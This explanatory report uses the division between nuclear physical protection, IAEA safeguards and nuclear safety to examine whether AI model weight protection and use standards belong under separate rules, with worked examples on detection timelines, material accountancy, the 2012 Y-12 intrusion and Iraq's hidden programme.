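# Nuclear Security, Safeguards and Safety as a Model for Dividing AI Security

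## What are the three nuclear regimes, and what would it mean to divide AI security the same way?

Civilian nuclear activity comes under three sets of rules. Physical protection guards against theft of nuclear material and sabotage of the material or the plants that hold it. Safeguards are international checks that a state is not secretly turning its civilian material into weapons. Nuclear safety aims to prevent accidents and limit the harm when one happens. The three overlap in practice, but each has its own treaties and addresses a different danger.

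Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from nuclear governance, and they could borrow this division of labour too. A company that develops an advanced AI model has to keep thieves from copying it and, if it sells access to the model, keep customers from abusing it. Whether those two jobs belong under one body of rules or two is an open question, and the nuclear case looks like a precedent for two.

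### The scarce ingredient of a bomb

Every type of nuclear weapon depends on fissile material, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in the 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. This material can sustain a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. The two common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and neither can be mined directly.

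The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variant) that a weapon needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, but the two isotopes are hard to separate because their chemical and physical properties are very similar. According to *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a primer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, enrichment is the main barrier to making a uranium bomb. Ordinary power reactors typically use fuel with 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while highly enriched uranium has at least 20 per cent and weapons-grade uranium usually has 90 per cent or more. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it when neutrons strike uranium, and a reprocessing plant then has to extract it chemically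 from spent fuel, which is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, international inspectors assume that eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first-generation bomb, and advanced weapons programmes can use as little as 3.5. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. Most of the uranium is in weapons or available for them, but about 430 tonnes of the plutonium is outside weapons use, much of it in civilian stores in Britain, France, Russia and Japan. Those 430 tonnes would be enough for more than 50,000 bombs at eight kilograms each.

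The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental organisation that deals with all three regimes. It was founded in 1957, is based in Vienna and has 182 member states. Its statute tasks it with promoting peaceful nuclear activities, running safeguards and developing safety standards. It has much more power over some regimes than others.

### One container, three dangers

A civilian fuel plant might store three kilograms of separated plutonium in a sealed container. Three such containers would be enough for a crude bomb. Even one exceeds the two-kilogram threshold at which unirradiated plutonium enters the highest category for physical protection, under the classification that the IAEA (2022) reprints in its glossary of safety and security terms.

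First, an employee could walk out with the container. This is a matter for physical protection, the older core of what officials now call nuclear security. The IAEA defines nuclear security in terms of "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts". The theft is unauthorized because the thief acts against the will of both the plant and the state, so both are on the defending side. The government decides what sort of attacker the plant must be able to defeat (the design basis threat), the operator protects the site, and police and border officers have to find the container if it leaves the site. Governments treat this work as a national responsibility. The IAEA helps when a state asks, but, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out, it has no legal authority over national protection programmes.

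Suppose the government takes the container. An official arrives with valid papers, the guards open the gate, and the plutonium goes to a weapons laboratory. Working locks and alarms cannot prevent this, because the government controls them. This is diversion, and safeguards exist to detect it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines diversion, for states under a comprehensive agreement, as the removal of material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore do not have to show why the government wanted the plutonium. They cannot stop the government from taking it, but the risk of early detection may deter it from trying. The IAEA offers other states "credible" assurance and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

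In the third case, a fire starts by accident in the store and the container fails. Most plutonium isotopes give off alpha particles, which are a fairly low hazard outside the body but a serious one inside it, so the danger is that workers and neighbours will breathe in plutonium. Nuclear safety covers this case. It uses reliable equipment, backup systems, margins for error and competent staff, with emergency plans for when those fail.

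The last case is close to the first. If an arsonist had lit the fire, the smoke would be just as harmful, but the event would also belong to security. The IAEA says in its glossary that there is no exact distinction between the general terms "safety" and "security". The regimes sort events roughly by who caused them and with what intent, and much less by the resulting damage.

The table compares the three regimes. It is based mainly on the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, written in 2023 by two expert groups that advise the agency.

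| Regime | Threat | Who is responsible | Main legal instrument | Role of the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Theft or sabotage, by insiders or outsiders | The state sets the requirements; the operator protects the site | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (in force 1987) and its Amendment (in force 2016) | Guidance, and advisory missions at a state's request |
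| Safeguards | Diversion by the state that holds the material | The state declares and accounts for its material; the IAEA verifies | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III, and each state's agreement with the IAEA | Verification, with a legal right to inspect |
| Nuclear safety | Accidents | The operator runs the plant safely; a national regulator supervises | Convention on Nuclear Safety (in force 1996) | Standards, and peer reviews at a state's request |

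The IAEA has a right to inspect only under safeguards, the middle row, and even there its reach depends on the state. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in 2024 the agency applied safeguards in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) only under voluntary agreements, at facilities it selected from lists those governments provided. Inspectors can therefore check for the second danger to the container, the one from the government, more fully in Japan than in Russia.

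The safety row is also limited, because the Convention on Nuclear Safety applies only to civil power plants on land and to storage facilities on the same site that serve the plant. It does not cover a container at a separate fuel factory, where safety depends mainly on national law, which may or may not follow the IAEA's voluntary standards.

The three regimes differ in the threats they address, their treaties and the powers of outside bodies, but one office can handle all three. In Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, a single regulator covers safety, security and safeguards. Australia and France each have two regulators, one for safety and another for security and the control of nuclear material. At the plant, one operator has to protect the container, keep records of it and stop it from catching fire.

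### Weights, access and use

A thief targeting an AI model would want its weights, which are a large collection of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets their values, and they hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for releasing weights in tiers, explains that this makes them central to the debate over openness in AI. Anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model and change it.

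Most people who use the leading models never have access to the weights. They send requests to the provider, which runs the model on its computers and returns only the answer. The provider can therefore filter requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts.

None of that constrains someone who holds the weights. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced "open-weight" models lag behind the best proprietary ones by only several months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users can more easily remove the protections from such a model, and that the developer cannot recall the weights after release. Both problems would also apply to a stolen copy.

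Two kinds of rule follow from this.

- **Weight protection** means measures that keep weights from theft, leaks and tampering. The American research organisation RAND grades such measures in five security levels, by the strength of the attacker they are supposed to withstand.
- **Use standards** are rules on how people may use a deployed model, and on what its provider must do to prevent and detect abuse. The tools for the second part, such as filters, account checks and monitoring, are misuse protections.

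An employee who copies a model's weights onto a drive has defeated weight protection, while a customer who uses a valid account to get the model to write working malware has defeated the misuse protections without obtaining the weights. Once a model's weights are published, they no longer need protection from theft, but preventing misuse becomes much harder because the developer no longer controls access to the model.

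### Two meanings of "safeguards"

AI companies and researchers often call protections against misuse "safeguards". The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) is subtitled "Technical Safeguards and Risk Management", but it is not about verifying states. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise warns that some models, even with safeguards, might enable acute misuse once their weights are open.

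Nuclear "safeguards" are an outside body's checks on a government, whereas AI "safeguards" are a company's restraints on its own product and customers, which need not involve anyone outside the company. A reader who applies the nuclear meaning to a company's announcement of "strong safeguards" will think that an outside body has verified something. Even nuclear officials vary slightly in how they use the word. The American regulator's glossary entry for *Safeguards* includes guards and security equipment for domestic plants, and gives the IAEA's meaning separately. From here on, "safeguards" means verification by the IAEA or a similar international body, and the AI measures are called "misuse protections".

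### Three regimes and a proposed two

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and sorted them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The IAEA features prominently in the third area. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several governance systems, calls IAEA safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. It also finds that they divide authority between national and international levels more clearly than any other case in its sample.

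Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are about who should oversee the technology. The narrower question here is whether the way nuclear governance divides its work gives a reason to put weight protection and use standards under separate rules, with separate duties and perhaps separate overseers. None of Hatz's four areas covers this question. One strategy she describes, by Hendrycks and colleagues, even places securing weights and preventing misuse by technical means side by side in a single non-proliferation policy. The argument from the nuclear division to an AI division is therefore largely a reconstruction, and critics have not tested it as they would a published argument.

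Critics of the broader analogy between AI and nuclear weapons say that AI is a general-purpose digital technology that is hard to detect, while nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military hardware. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts and because we learn something even from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of making the comparison, but copying the nuclear division would be justified only if the reasons for it also hold for AI. Not all nuclear experts are content with that division either. The IAEA's two advisory groups want policy makers to consider safety and security together, and would like the two fields to share at least a glossary.

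The proposed AI division also has only two parts, while the nuclear side has three regimes. Weight protection clearly corresponds to physical protection, because both keep thieves away from something dangerous. Use standards have no clear counterpart. A customer who asks for malware is not a thief, since the provider sold him access. He is also not a government breaking a treaty, and what he does is deliberate rather than accidental. Use standards could be compared to safeguards, because both concern what someone does with a thing he lawfully has, or to nuclear safety, because both govern the running of a facility that serves the public. The choice matters because the first comparison suggests outside inspectors and the second suggests a national licensing authority.

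The two-part scheme does not cover diversion. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer or government that lawfully holds a model's weights and itself uses them for a forbidden purpose. Securing the weights would not stop this, and neither would filtering customers' requests.

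## How does physical protection keep nuclear material from being stolen?

Physical protection uses barriers, sensors, guards and staff checks to detect thieves early and stop them before they get away. A treaty requires states to have such a system, but most of the practical detail is in recommendations that states need not follow unless they have promised a trading partner that they will.

### What binds states and what is only advice

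The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and came into force in 1987. According to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, by three officials of Australia's safeguards office (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), the convention mainly concerned international transport. It dealt with which material to protect and what to report, and much less with how to protect the material. A state that joined could still decide for itself how to guard the plutonium in its own stores.

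The 2005 Amendment, in force since 2016, closed much of that gap. The *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023) extends the Convention to civilian nuclear facilities and to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport. It also covers sabotage, meaning a deliberate act that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. Each member state must set up a protection regime, pass laws for it and name an authority to carry them out.

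The Amendment lists twelve "Fundamental Principles", which include defence in depth, contingency plans and confidentiality. States must apply them, but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and the principles contain no figures for guards, fences or vault walls. A government may also exempt material if it reasonably decides that the material does not need to be under the regime. The Convention does not cover military material, so it excludes most of the world's highly enriched uranium, which is in weapons or available for them.

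The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, gives states detailed advice on physical protection. The longer guide to carrying it out, the IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, is also advice. It explains that "should" indicates an international consensus that states need to take a recommended measure or an equivalent one.

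Trade agreements and export rules can make the advice binding. Everton and colleagues report that all of Australia's uranium supply agreements require each party to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material covered, and that the United States and Canada have similar clauses. An American export rule, reproduced by the legal website FindLaw as of January 2025, requires recipient countries to provide protection "at least comparable" to Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225. Some agreements also let the supplier visit facilities. Under one between the United States and India, visitors to certain reprocessing plants may observe the perimeter and entry points, see the central alarm station and write a confidential joint report.

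These obligations come from a particular trade relationship, so they leave gaps. For example, a country that makes plutonium from its own uranium in its own reactors may have no supplier to impose them.

### Categories of material

INFCIRC/225 sorts nuclear material by how hard it would be to turn into a bomb, and recommends stronger protection for material that would be easier to turn into one. The thresholds below are from *Appendix M to Part 110*, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reprints the IAEA's table. They apply to unirradiated material, and the uranium weights count only the uranium-235.

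| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 10–20% | – | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above natural but below 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

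Uranium-233, which can also fuel a bomb, has the same thresholds as plutonium. For enriched uranium, the thresholds in the table refer only to the mass of uranium-235, so a store reaches Category I with about 5.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 25 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent.

The IAEA asks only for prudent management of material below Category III. Category III material should be kept in at least a limited access area, and an ordinary site fence may be enough to enclose it. Category II material should be kept in a protected area with stronger barriers and alarms, and the operator should regularly test the whole system, including whether guards arrive in time. Category I material should be kept in an inner area within the protected area. The IAEA recommends exercises there at least once a year, such as a mock attack in which one team plays the intruders, and suggests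 that operators consider having independent experts review the results.

States may protect spent fuel less strictly because it is dangerous to handle. If the radiation one metre away exceeds one gray per hour, enough to start seriously harming a handler within an hour, a state may move the material down one category. This rule made sense for thieves who wanted to survive. Revision 5 keeps it but asks states to consider carefully whether to use it if their likely attackers are willing to die. Everton and colleagues thought this small change could affect security systems more than anything else in the revision, because plants that had relied on the lower category might have to rebuild their defences.

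### The design basis threat

Whether a vault door is strong enough depends on who attacks it and with what tools. The government therefore defines a design basis threat in advance, which is a description of the attacker that the plant must be able to defeat. It specifies the number of people, their skills, their weapons and any help from inside. A hypothetical example is six people with rifles and explosives, plus one employee who gives them the floor plan.

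The IAEA considers the probability of such an attack very difficult to quantify, and suggests that for planning it may be enough to assume that someone will try. Planners then have to work out whether the attempt would succeed.

A regulator can give the operator the design basis threat and let it design a system to counter that threat, or prescribe the measures itself. Under either approach, the state should base its requirements for Category I material on a design basis threat. The state also has to decide which attacks from a distance, such as a portable missile or a deliberate plane crash, the operator must prepare for, and it is responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

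Governments can change the description without new international rules. The draft of Revision 5 did not contain the word "terrorism", even though it was the first revision after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Everton and colleagues, the previous revision had already introduced the design basis threat, which was flexible enough for governments to add terrorists to the attackers they planned for. The IAEA advises governments to keep the threat under review and operators to adjust their defences when it changes.

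### Detection, delay and response

Defence in depth means that a thief has to defeat several protective measures in sequence to reach the material. The measures also have to be balanced across routes, since a steel door is of little use beside a thin wall. No barrier holds forever, so barriers are meant to delay the thief until armed guards arrive, which works only if someone has detected him.

The IAEA breaks detection into four steps: a sensor reacts, the alarm signal starts, the signal reaches the people on watch, and they work out what caused it. Until the last step is complete, they have not detected anything. The defence then succeeds in time only if

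**delay remaining after the first sensor reacts > time to assess the alarm + time for guards to reach the thieves.**

The right-hand side is the response time. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a gang breaking into a plutonium store needs the following times:

- 1 minute to cut the outer fence
- 2 minutes to cross open ground and cut the inner fence
- 4 minutes to break into the building
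- 6 minutes to open the vault
- 3 minutes to carry the container off the site

The theft takes 16 minutes. After 1 minute, the gang gets through the outer fence and sets off a sensor, which leaves 15 minutes of delay. Staff need 1 minute to assess the alarm and the guards need another 9 to arrive, so the response time is 10 minutes. The guards reach the gang at minute 11, while it is still working on the vault.

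The table shows what happens when parts of this system change. If the outer sensor isn't working, no sensor reacts until the gang enters the building at minute 7.

| Case (all numbers invented) | First sensor reacts | Gang leaves the site | Delay remaining | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Minute 1 | Minute 16 | 15 min | 10 min | Guards arrive 5 minutes early |
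| Outer sensor is dead | Minute 7 | Minute 16 | 9 min | 10 min | Guards arrive 1 minute late |
| Outer sensor is dead; operator adds a 5-minute barrier outside the fence | Minute 12 | Minute 21 | 9 min | 10 min | Guards arrive 1 minute late |
| Outer sensor is dead; vault takes 2 minutes longer to open | Minute 7 | Minute 18 | 11 min | 10 min | Guards arrive 1 minute early |
| Sensors work; staff take 7 minutes to assess the alarm | Minute 1 | Minute 16 | 15 min | 16 min | Guards arrive 1 minute late |

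The new outer barrier adds five minutes to the theft but doesn't help the defence, because the gang is still undetected during that time. For this reason, the IAEA counts only delay after detection, although an outer barrier may still deter some thieves. Two extra minutes at the vault are enough to save the plutonium. In the last row, the barriers and sensors are the same as in the first, but the gang escapes because the people watching the alarms are slow.

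Real evaluations also have to allow for chance. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that a sensor detects the gang, the same chance that the alarm gets through, and the same chance that staff assess it correctly (again invented figures). The chance that all three go right is only about 86 per cent. Analysts repeat the calculation for each credible route, and the IAEA suggests rating the whole system by its weakest result. Guards who arrive in time still have to overpower the gang, and the IAEA warns that computer simulations of such a fight cannot fully replace exercises with people on the site.

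A saboteur gives the guards less time than a thief, since he does not have to get out again with the material.

### Insiders and confidentiality

The calculation works best against outsiders. The IAEA defines an insider as someone with authorized access to a plant, or to sensitive information about it, who could steal, commit sabotage or help others do so. An insider could be a manager, a contractor, an inspector or even a visitor. They may pass through the fences with a valid badge, know where the cameras point and have the authority to tell a colleague to look away.

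An employee can also steal material gradually, which the IAEA calls protracted theft. Analysts can put a sudden theft by an employee on a timeline because it has a start and a finish. But an employee who took 50 grams of plutonium on each of 40 working days would have two kilograms, enough for Category I, without ever setting off a pursuit.

Nuclear plants reduce the risk of insider theft by limiting what any one person can do. They check whether staff are trustworthy, restrict who may enter each area, lock equipment even inside controlled rooms and keep sensitive areas under continuous surveillance. Searches and radiation detectors at the exits may catch material on its way out. Material accountancy, the measuring and record-keeping that also supports international safeguards, can reveal small losses that fence alarms would miss. The measures must still let people do their jobs, because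 staff may look for ways around rules they find too awkward.

Confidentiality is another of the Amendment's principles, partly because of insiders. States should protect information that would help an attacker if it leaked, and the IAEA advises plants to treat even the list of possible targets as sensitive. Some defenses have to be visible, however. Bright lights and visible patrols may deter a thief, but they also reveal some of the security he would have to get past.

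### Finding and recovering stolen material

The Amendment requires states to have measures to quickly locate missing or stolen material and, where appropriate, recover it. After a theft, a state must take steps as soon as possible to inform other countries that appear to be affected. If a country asks for help with recovery, the others must cooperate "to the maximum feasible extent", within their national laws, and ensure the return of any material they find.

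A plant's operator first has to notice the loss, perhaps through an alarm, a search at the gate or a discrepancy in the accounts. The IAEA advises the operator to then take an emergency inventory, tell the authorities what is missing and search the site. Where the law allows, the operator's staff may pursue the thieves off the site. They should treat the storeroom as a possible crime scene and make sure the remaining material is still under guard. When someone finds the stolen container, the operator should secure it on the spot before returning it to a proper facility.

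Recovery is worth this effort because the container is a physical object. If the police get it back with its contents intact, the thieves no longer have the plutonium.

### The 2012 intrusion at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium and makes parts for nuclear weapons. The Convention does not cover it because it is a weapons site, but it relied on the same combination of detection, delay and response. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012.

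Before dawn on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two army veterans, aged 57 and 63, cut their way to the building that holds the uranium. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *USA v. Megan Rice* (Sixth Circuit, 2015), they passed four layers of fences, painted anti-war slogans, splashed blood and struck a corner of the building with small hammers. When a guard finally came, they offered him bread. They caused about $8,000 of damage, and the government shut the plant for 15 days to find out what had gone wrong.

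*Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) is the official report by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the site. The inquiry counted three fences around the uranium building and found that failures in alarm response, equipment, communications, contracts and oversight together let the protesters get so far. Staff knew at once that several alarms had sounded, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One guard inside the building checked with a movable camera that he was not supposed to use for this purpose, and he missed the intruders even though it showed them. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

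The first officer to arrive did not notice the three until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender. Even then, he did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them take things out of their backpacks.

A fixed camera that covered the point of entry had also been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. In the meantime, guards were supposed to check in person whenever an alarm sounded in an area with broken equipment. Such substitutes had become routine, and a senior security official thought that they and the frequent false alarms may have made the guards complacent. The managers had dropped plans for an additional barrier around the building, a decision that some officials attributed to the budget.

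Oversight had not caught any of this. One contractor ran the security equipment and another supplied the guards, so nobody below the government was responsible for both. The government's local office sent positive quarterly reports to headquarters, but senior officials told the inquiry that those reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments. The agency in charge of Y-12 pointed out that a review two months before the break-in had found a high probability of detecting intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General replied that this review had covered only the alarm system, which left out the people who had to respond to it.

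The protesters never entered the building or tried to take uranium, so the episode does not prove that thieves could have stolen any. It also did not test the vault or the guards' response to an armed gang. But three unarmed people reached the outer wall of one of the country's most heavily guarded storage buildings and had time to paint slogans on it.

The repairs also had problems. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that, during the government's follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of a test for guards in a guard official's vehicle the day before some of the guards were due to take it. Y-12 spent more than $50 million on a more sensitive alarm system but connected it to old sensors and wiring. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 per cent when the system came into use. These alarms, which take up attention that staff need for real ones, averaged more than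 35 per cent of the alarms operators handled between May 2012 and July 2014, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015).

### International review by invitation

The American inspectors could demand answers at Y-12 because they worked for the government that owned it. No foreign body has a comparable right under the Convention, even at civilian sites. The Amendment leaves responsibility for physical protection "entirely" with each state. A state "may" consult other countries or the IAEA about its domestic system but does not have to, and it can withhold any information that would endanger its security or the protection of its material. The IAEA's advisory missions therefore visit only when a state requests them.

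This restraint is sensible because a detailed report on the weak points of a plutonium store would be very useful to a thief, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A government also has its own motive to prevent theft, whether or not foreigners are watching.

Y-12 shows the limits of that second reason. The American government had a strong motive to protect its uranium and still believed reports that were far too favourable. If another government made the same mistake about a civilian store and material was stolen, a bomb made from it could harm people in neighbouring countries. Those countries could not have insisted on checking the store's security unless a supply agreement gave them a right to visit.

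## How do IAEA safeguards detect diversion by a state?

Safeguards, unlike physical protection, give foreign inspectors the right to enter a country's nuclear sites, measure the material and compare the results with the government's reports. The method resembles a financial audit, in which the state keeps the books and the IAEA checks them. It depends on the state declaring its material and letting inspectors reach it. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and since June 2025 bombing and Iranian refusals have kept inspectors away from Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

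### The duty to accept inspectors

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, this duty covers activities under the state's control anywhere, including at plants it builds abroad. The same article forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to any country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material.

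The treaty leaves the details to an agreement between each state and the IAEA. The standard text dates from 1972 and is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Officials call these agreements "comprehensive" because they cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Their stated aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

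INFCIRC/153 does not define "timely" or "significant". In 1977, an IAEA advisory group of technical experts proposed figures for both as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. This history comes from *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a critique by a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

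### How much material, and how soon

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. These amounts allow for processing losses, so they are larger than the amount in the finished bomb. They are also larger than the Category I thresholds for physical protection.

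The timeliness goals depend on how fast a state could turn the material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the secret workshops, practised with substitute metals and assembled the rest of the bomb.

| Material | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
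| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as fresh plutonium fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may allow itself longer in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

Cochran thinks both sets of figures are too lax. He finds the estimate of 7 to 10 days realistic because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Inspectors who check monthly could therefore discover the loss three weeks after the state had finished its parts. Even if they discovered it immediately, there would be too little time for the IAEA to write a report and for diplomats to act on it. He adds that tight budgets and resistance from member countries keep inspections less frequent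 than the goals imply.

He and his colleagues had also argued for cutting the significant quantities by a factor of about eight. They estimated that a technically advanced country could make a small, one-kiloton fission weapon from one kilogram of plutonium. The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms is for a first-generation bomb, such as the one dropped on Nagasaki, which contained about six kilograms. A lower figure would be hard to use because inspectors at a large plant already struggle to detect the loss of eight kilograms.

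The objection about timing is harder to answer if safeguards are meant to stop a government from building a bomb, not just deter it. A government that expects to be exposed within a month or two has to consider how other countries will respond while it still has one bomb or none, and that may be enough to deter it.

### Balancing the books

The basic tool is material accountancy. The operator divides a plant into "material balance areas", zones in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The work in each area then goes as follows:

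1. The operator measures all the nuclear material in the area, which gives the opening stock.
2. Staff measure and record every receipt and shipment over the following months.
3. The operator takes stock again, typically after about a year.
4. The state reports the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors compare them with the plant's records and measure some of the material themselves.

The test is whether the second stocktaking agrees with the records. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

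**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fuel workshop starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 50. According to its books, it should now hold 310 kilograms, but staff measure 309.2. The 800-gram difference may be due to dust in the filters or a slightly inaccurate scale, or someone may have taken the plutonium. The difference is almost never exactly zero, and it is negative when staff measure more than the books show.

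The formula uses the operator's own numbers, which a government planning diversion can falsify. The government could replace three of the three-kilogram containers described earlier with dummies and report an unchanged stock. The calculated material unaccounted for would then be zero, even though nine kilograms were missing.

Inspectors guard against this by measuring containers chosen at random. If three of the 100 containers in a store are dummies, inspectors who measure ten have only a 27 per cent chance of picking at least one. They would have to measure 54 for a chance of about 91 per cent.

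### Measurement error at a large plant

Containers are at least easy to count. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and moves plutonium through tanks and pipes as a liquid, so staff have to work out the amount from volumes and samples. Small percentage errors then add up to a lot of plutonium. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent:

**1% × 8,000 kg = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities**

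The example is hypothetical, but Cochran gives similar figures for real plants. He puts the usual discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what a reprocessing plant handles. For a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1 per cent of it plutonium, that is 4 to 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran concludes that a state could divert a significant quantity from one of them in about a month without detection.

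Inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an investigation. Suppose the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation of the measurement error, and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of balances at an honest plant. If the errors are normally distributed, they would set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. A state that took eight kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent.

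More frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through the plant between stocktakings. The table applies the same 1 per cent error and the same false-alarm rate to shorter periods.

| Balance | Plutonium handled in the period | Standard deviation | Alarm threshold | Chance of an alarm if the state takes 8 kg at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 132 kg | 6% |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 11 kg | 33% |
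| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 2.5 kg | More than 99% |

These numbers overstate how well a weekly balance would work. A real plant always has some plutonium in its pipes and tanks, and the error in measuring that stock does not shrink when the period gets shorter. Fifty-two balances a year would also produce two or three false alarms, each of which inspectors would have to investigate.

A government could instead take about 150 grams a week. It would have its eight kilograms within a year, and the chance of an alarm in any given week would again be only 6 per cent. Analysts therefore also look at the running total. If the weekly errors are random, many cancel out and the uncertainty for the year falls to about 11 kilograms, but if they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up to 80 kilograms again.

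### Seals, cameras and swabs

Measurement alone leaves much room for diversion, so inspectors also try to detect any movement of material between their visits. After measuring a container, an inspector can close it with a seal that shows any tampering. Cameras record the places where a heavy flask of spent fuel would have to pass.

If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement without repeating it. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it is broken, inspectors have to measure everything again, and the new measurement shows only what is there now, not where any missing material has gone.

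The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025. It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The operator of an enrichment plant could secretly enrich uranium beyond the declared level. Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have checked for this by swabbing surfaces near the centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes) and sending the swabs to a laboratory. It is difficult for a plant to avoid leaving stray particles, and the analysis is precise enough to reveal highly enriched uranium in a plant that should make only fuel.

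Swabs work only at sites inspectors can enter. Cochran quotes an estimate by the physicist Marvin Miller that a hidden centrifuge plant could produce 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year, close to one significant quantity. The plant would need about 500 square metres of floor space and probably less than 100 kilowatts of power, and it would leak very little uranium into the outside air.

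### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, and found nothing missing.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. They discovered a large undeclared programme to design a bomb and to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators and centrifuges. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had not visited because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there. The accounts of the reactor fuel had been correct, but they covered only the material that Iraq chose to declare.

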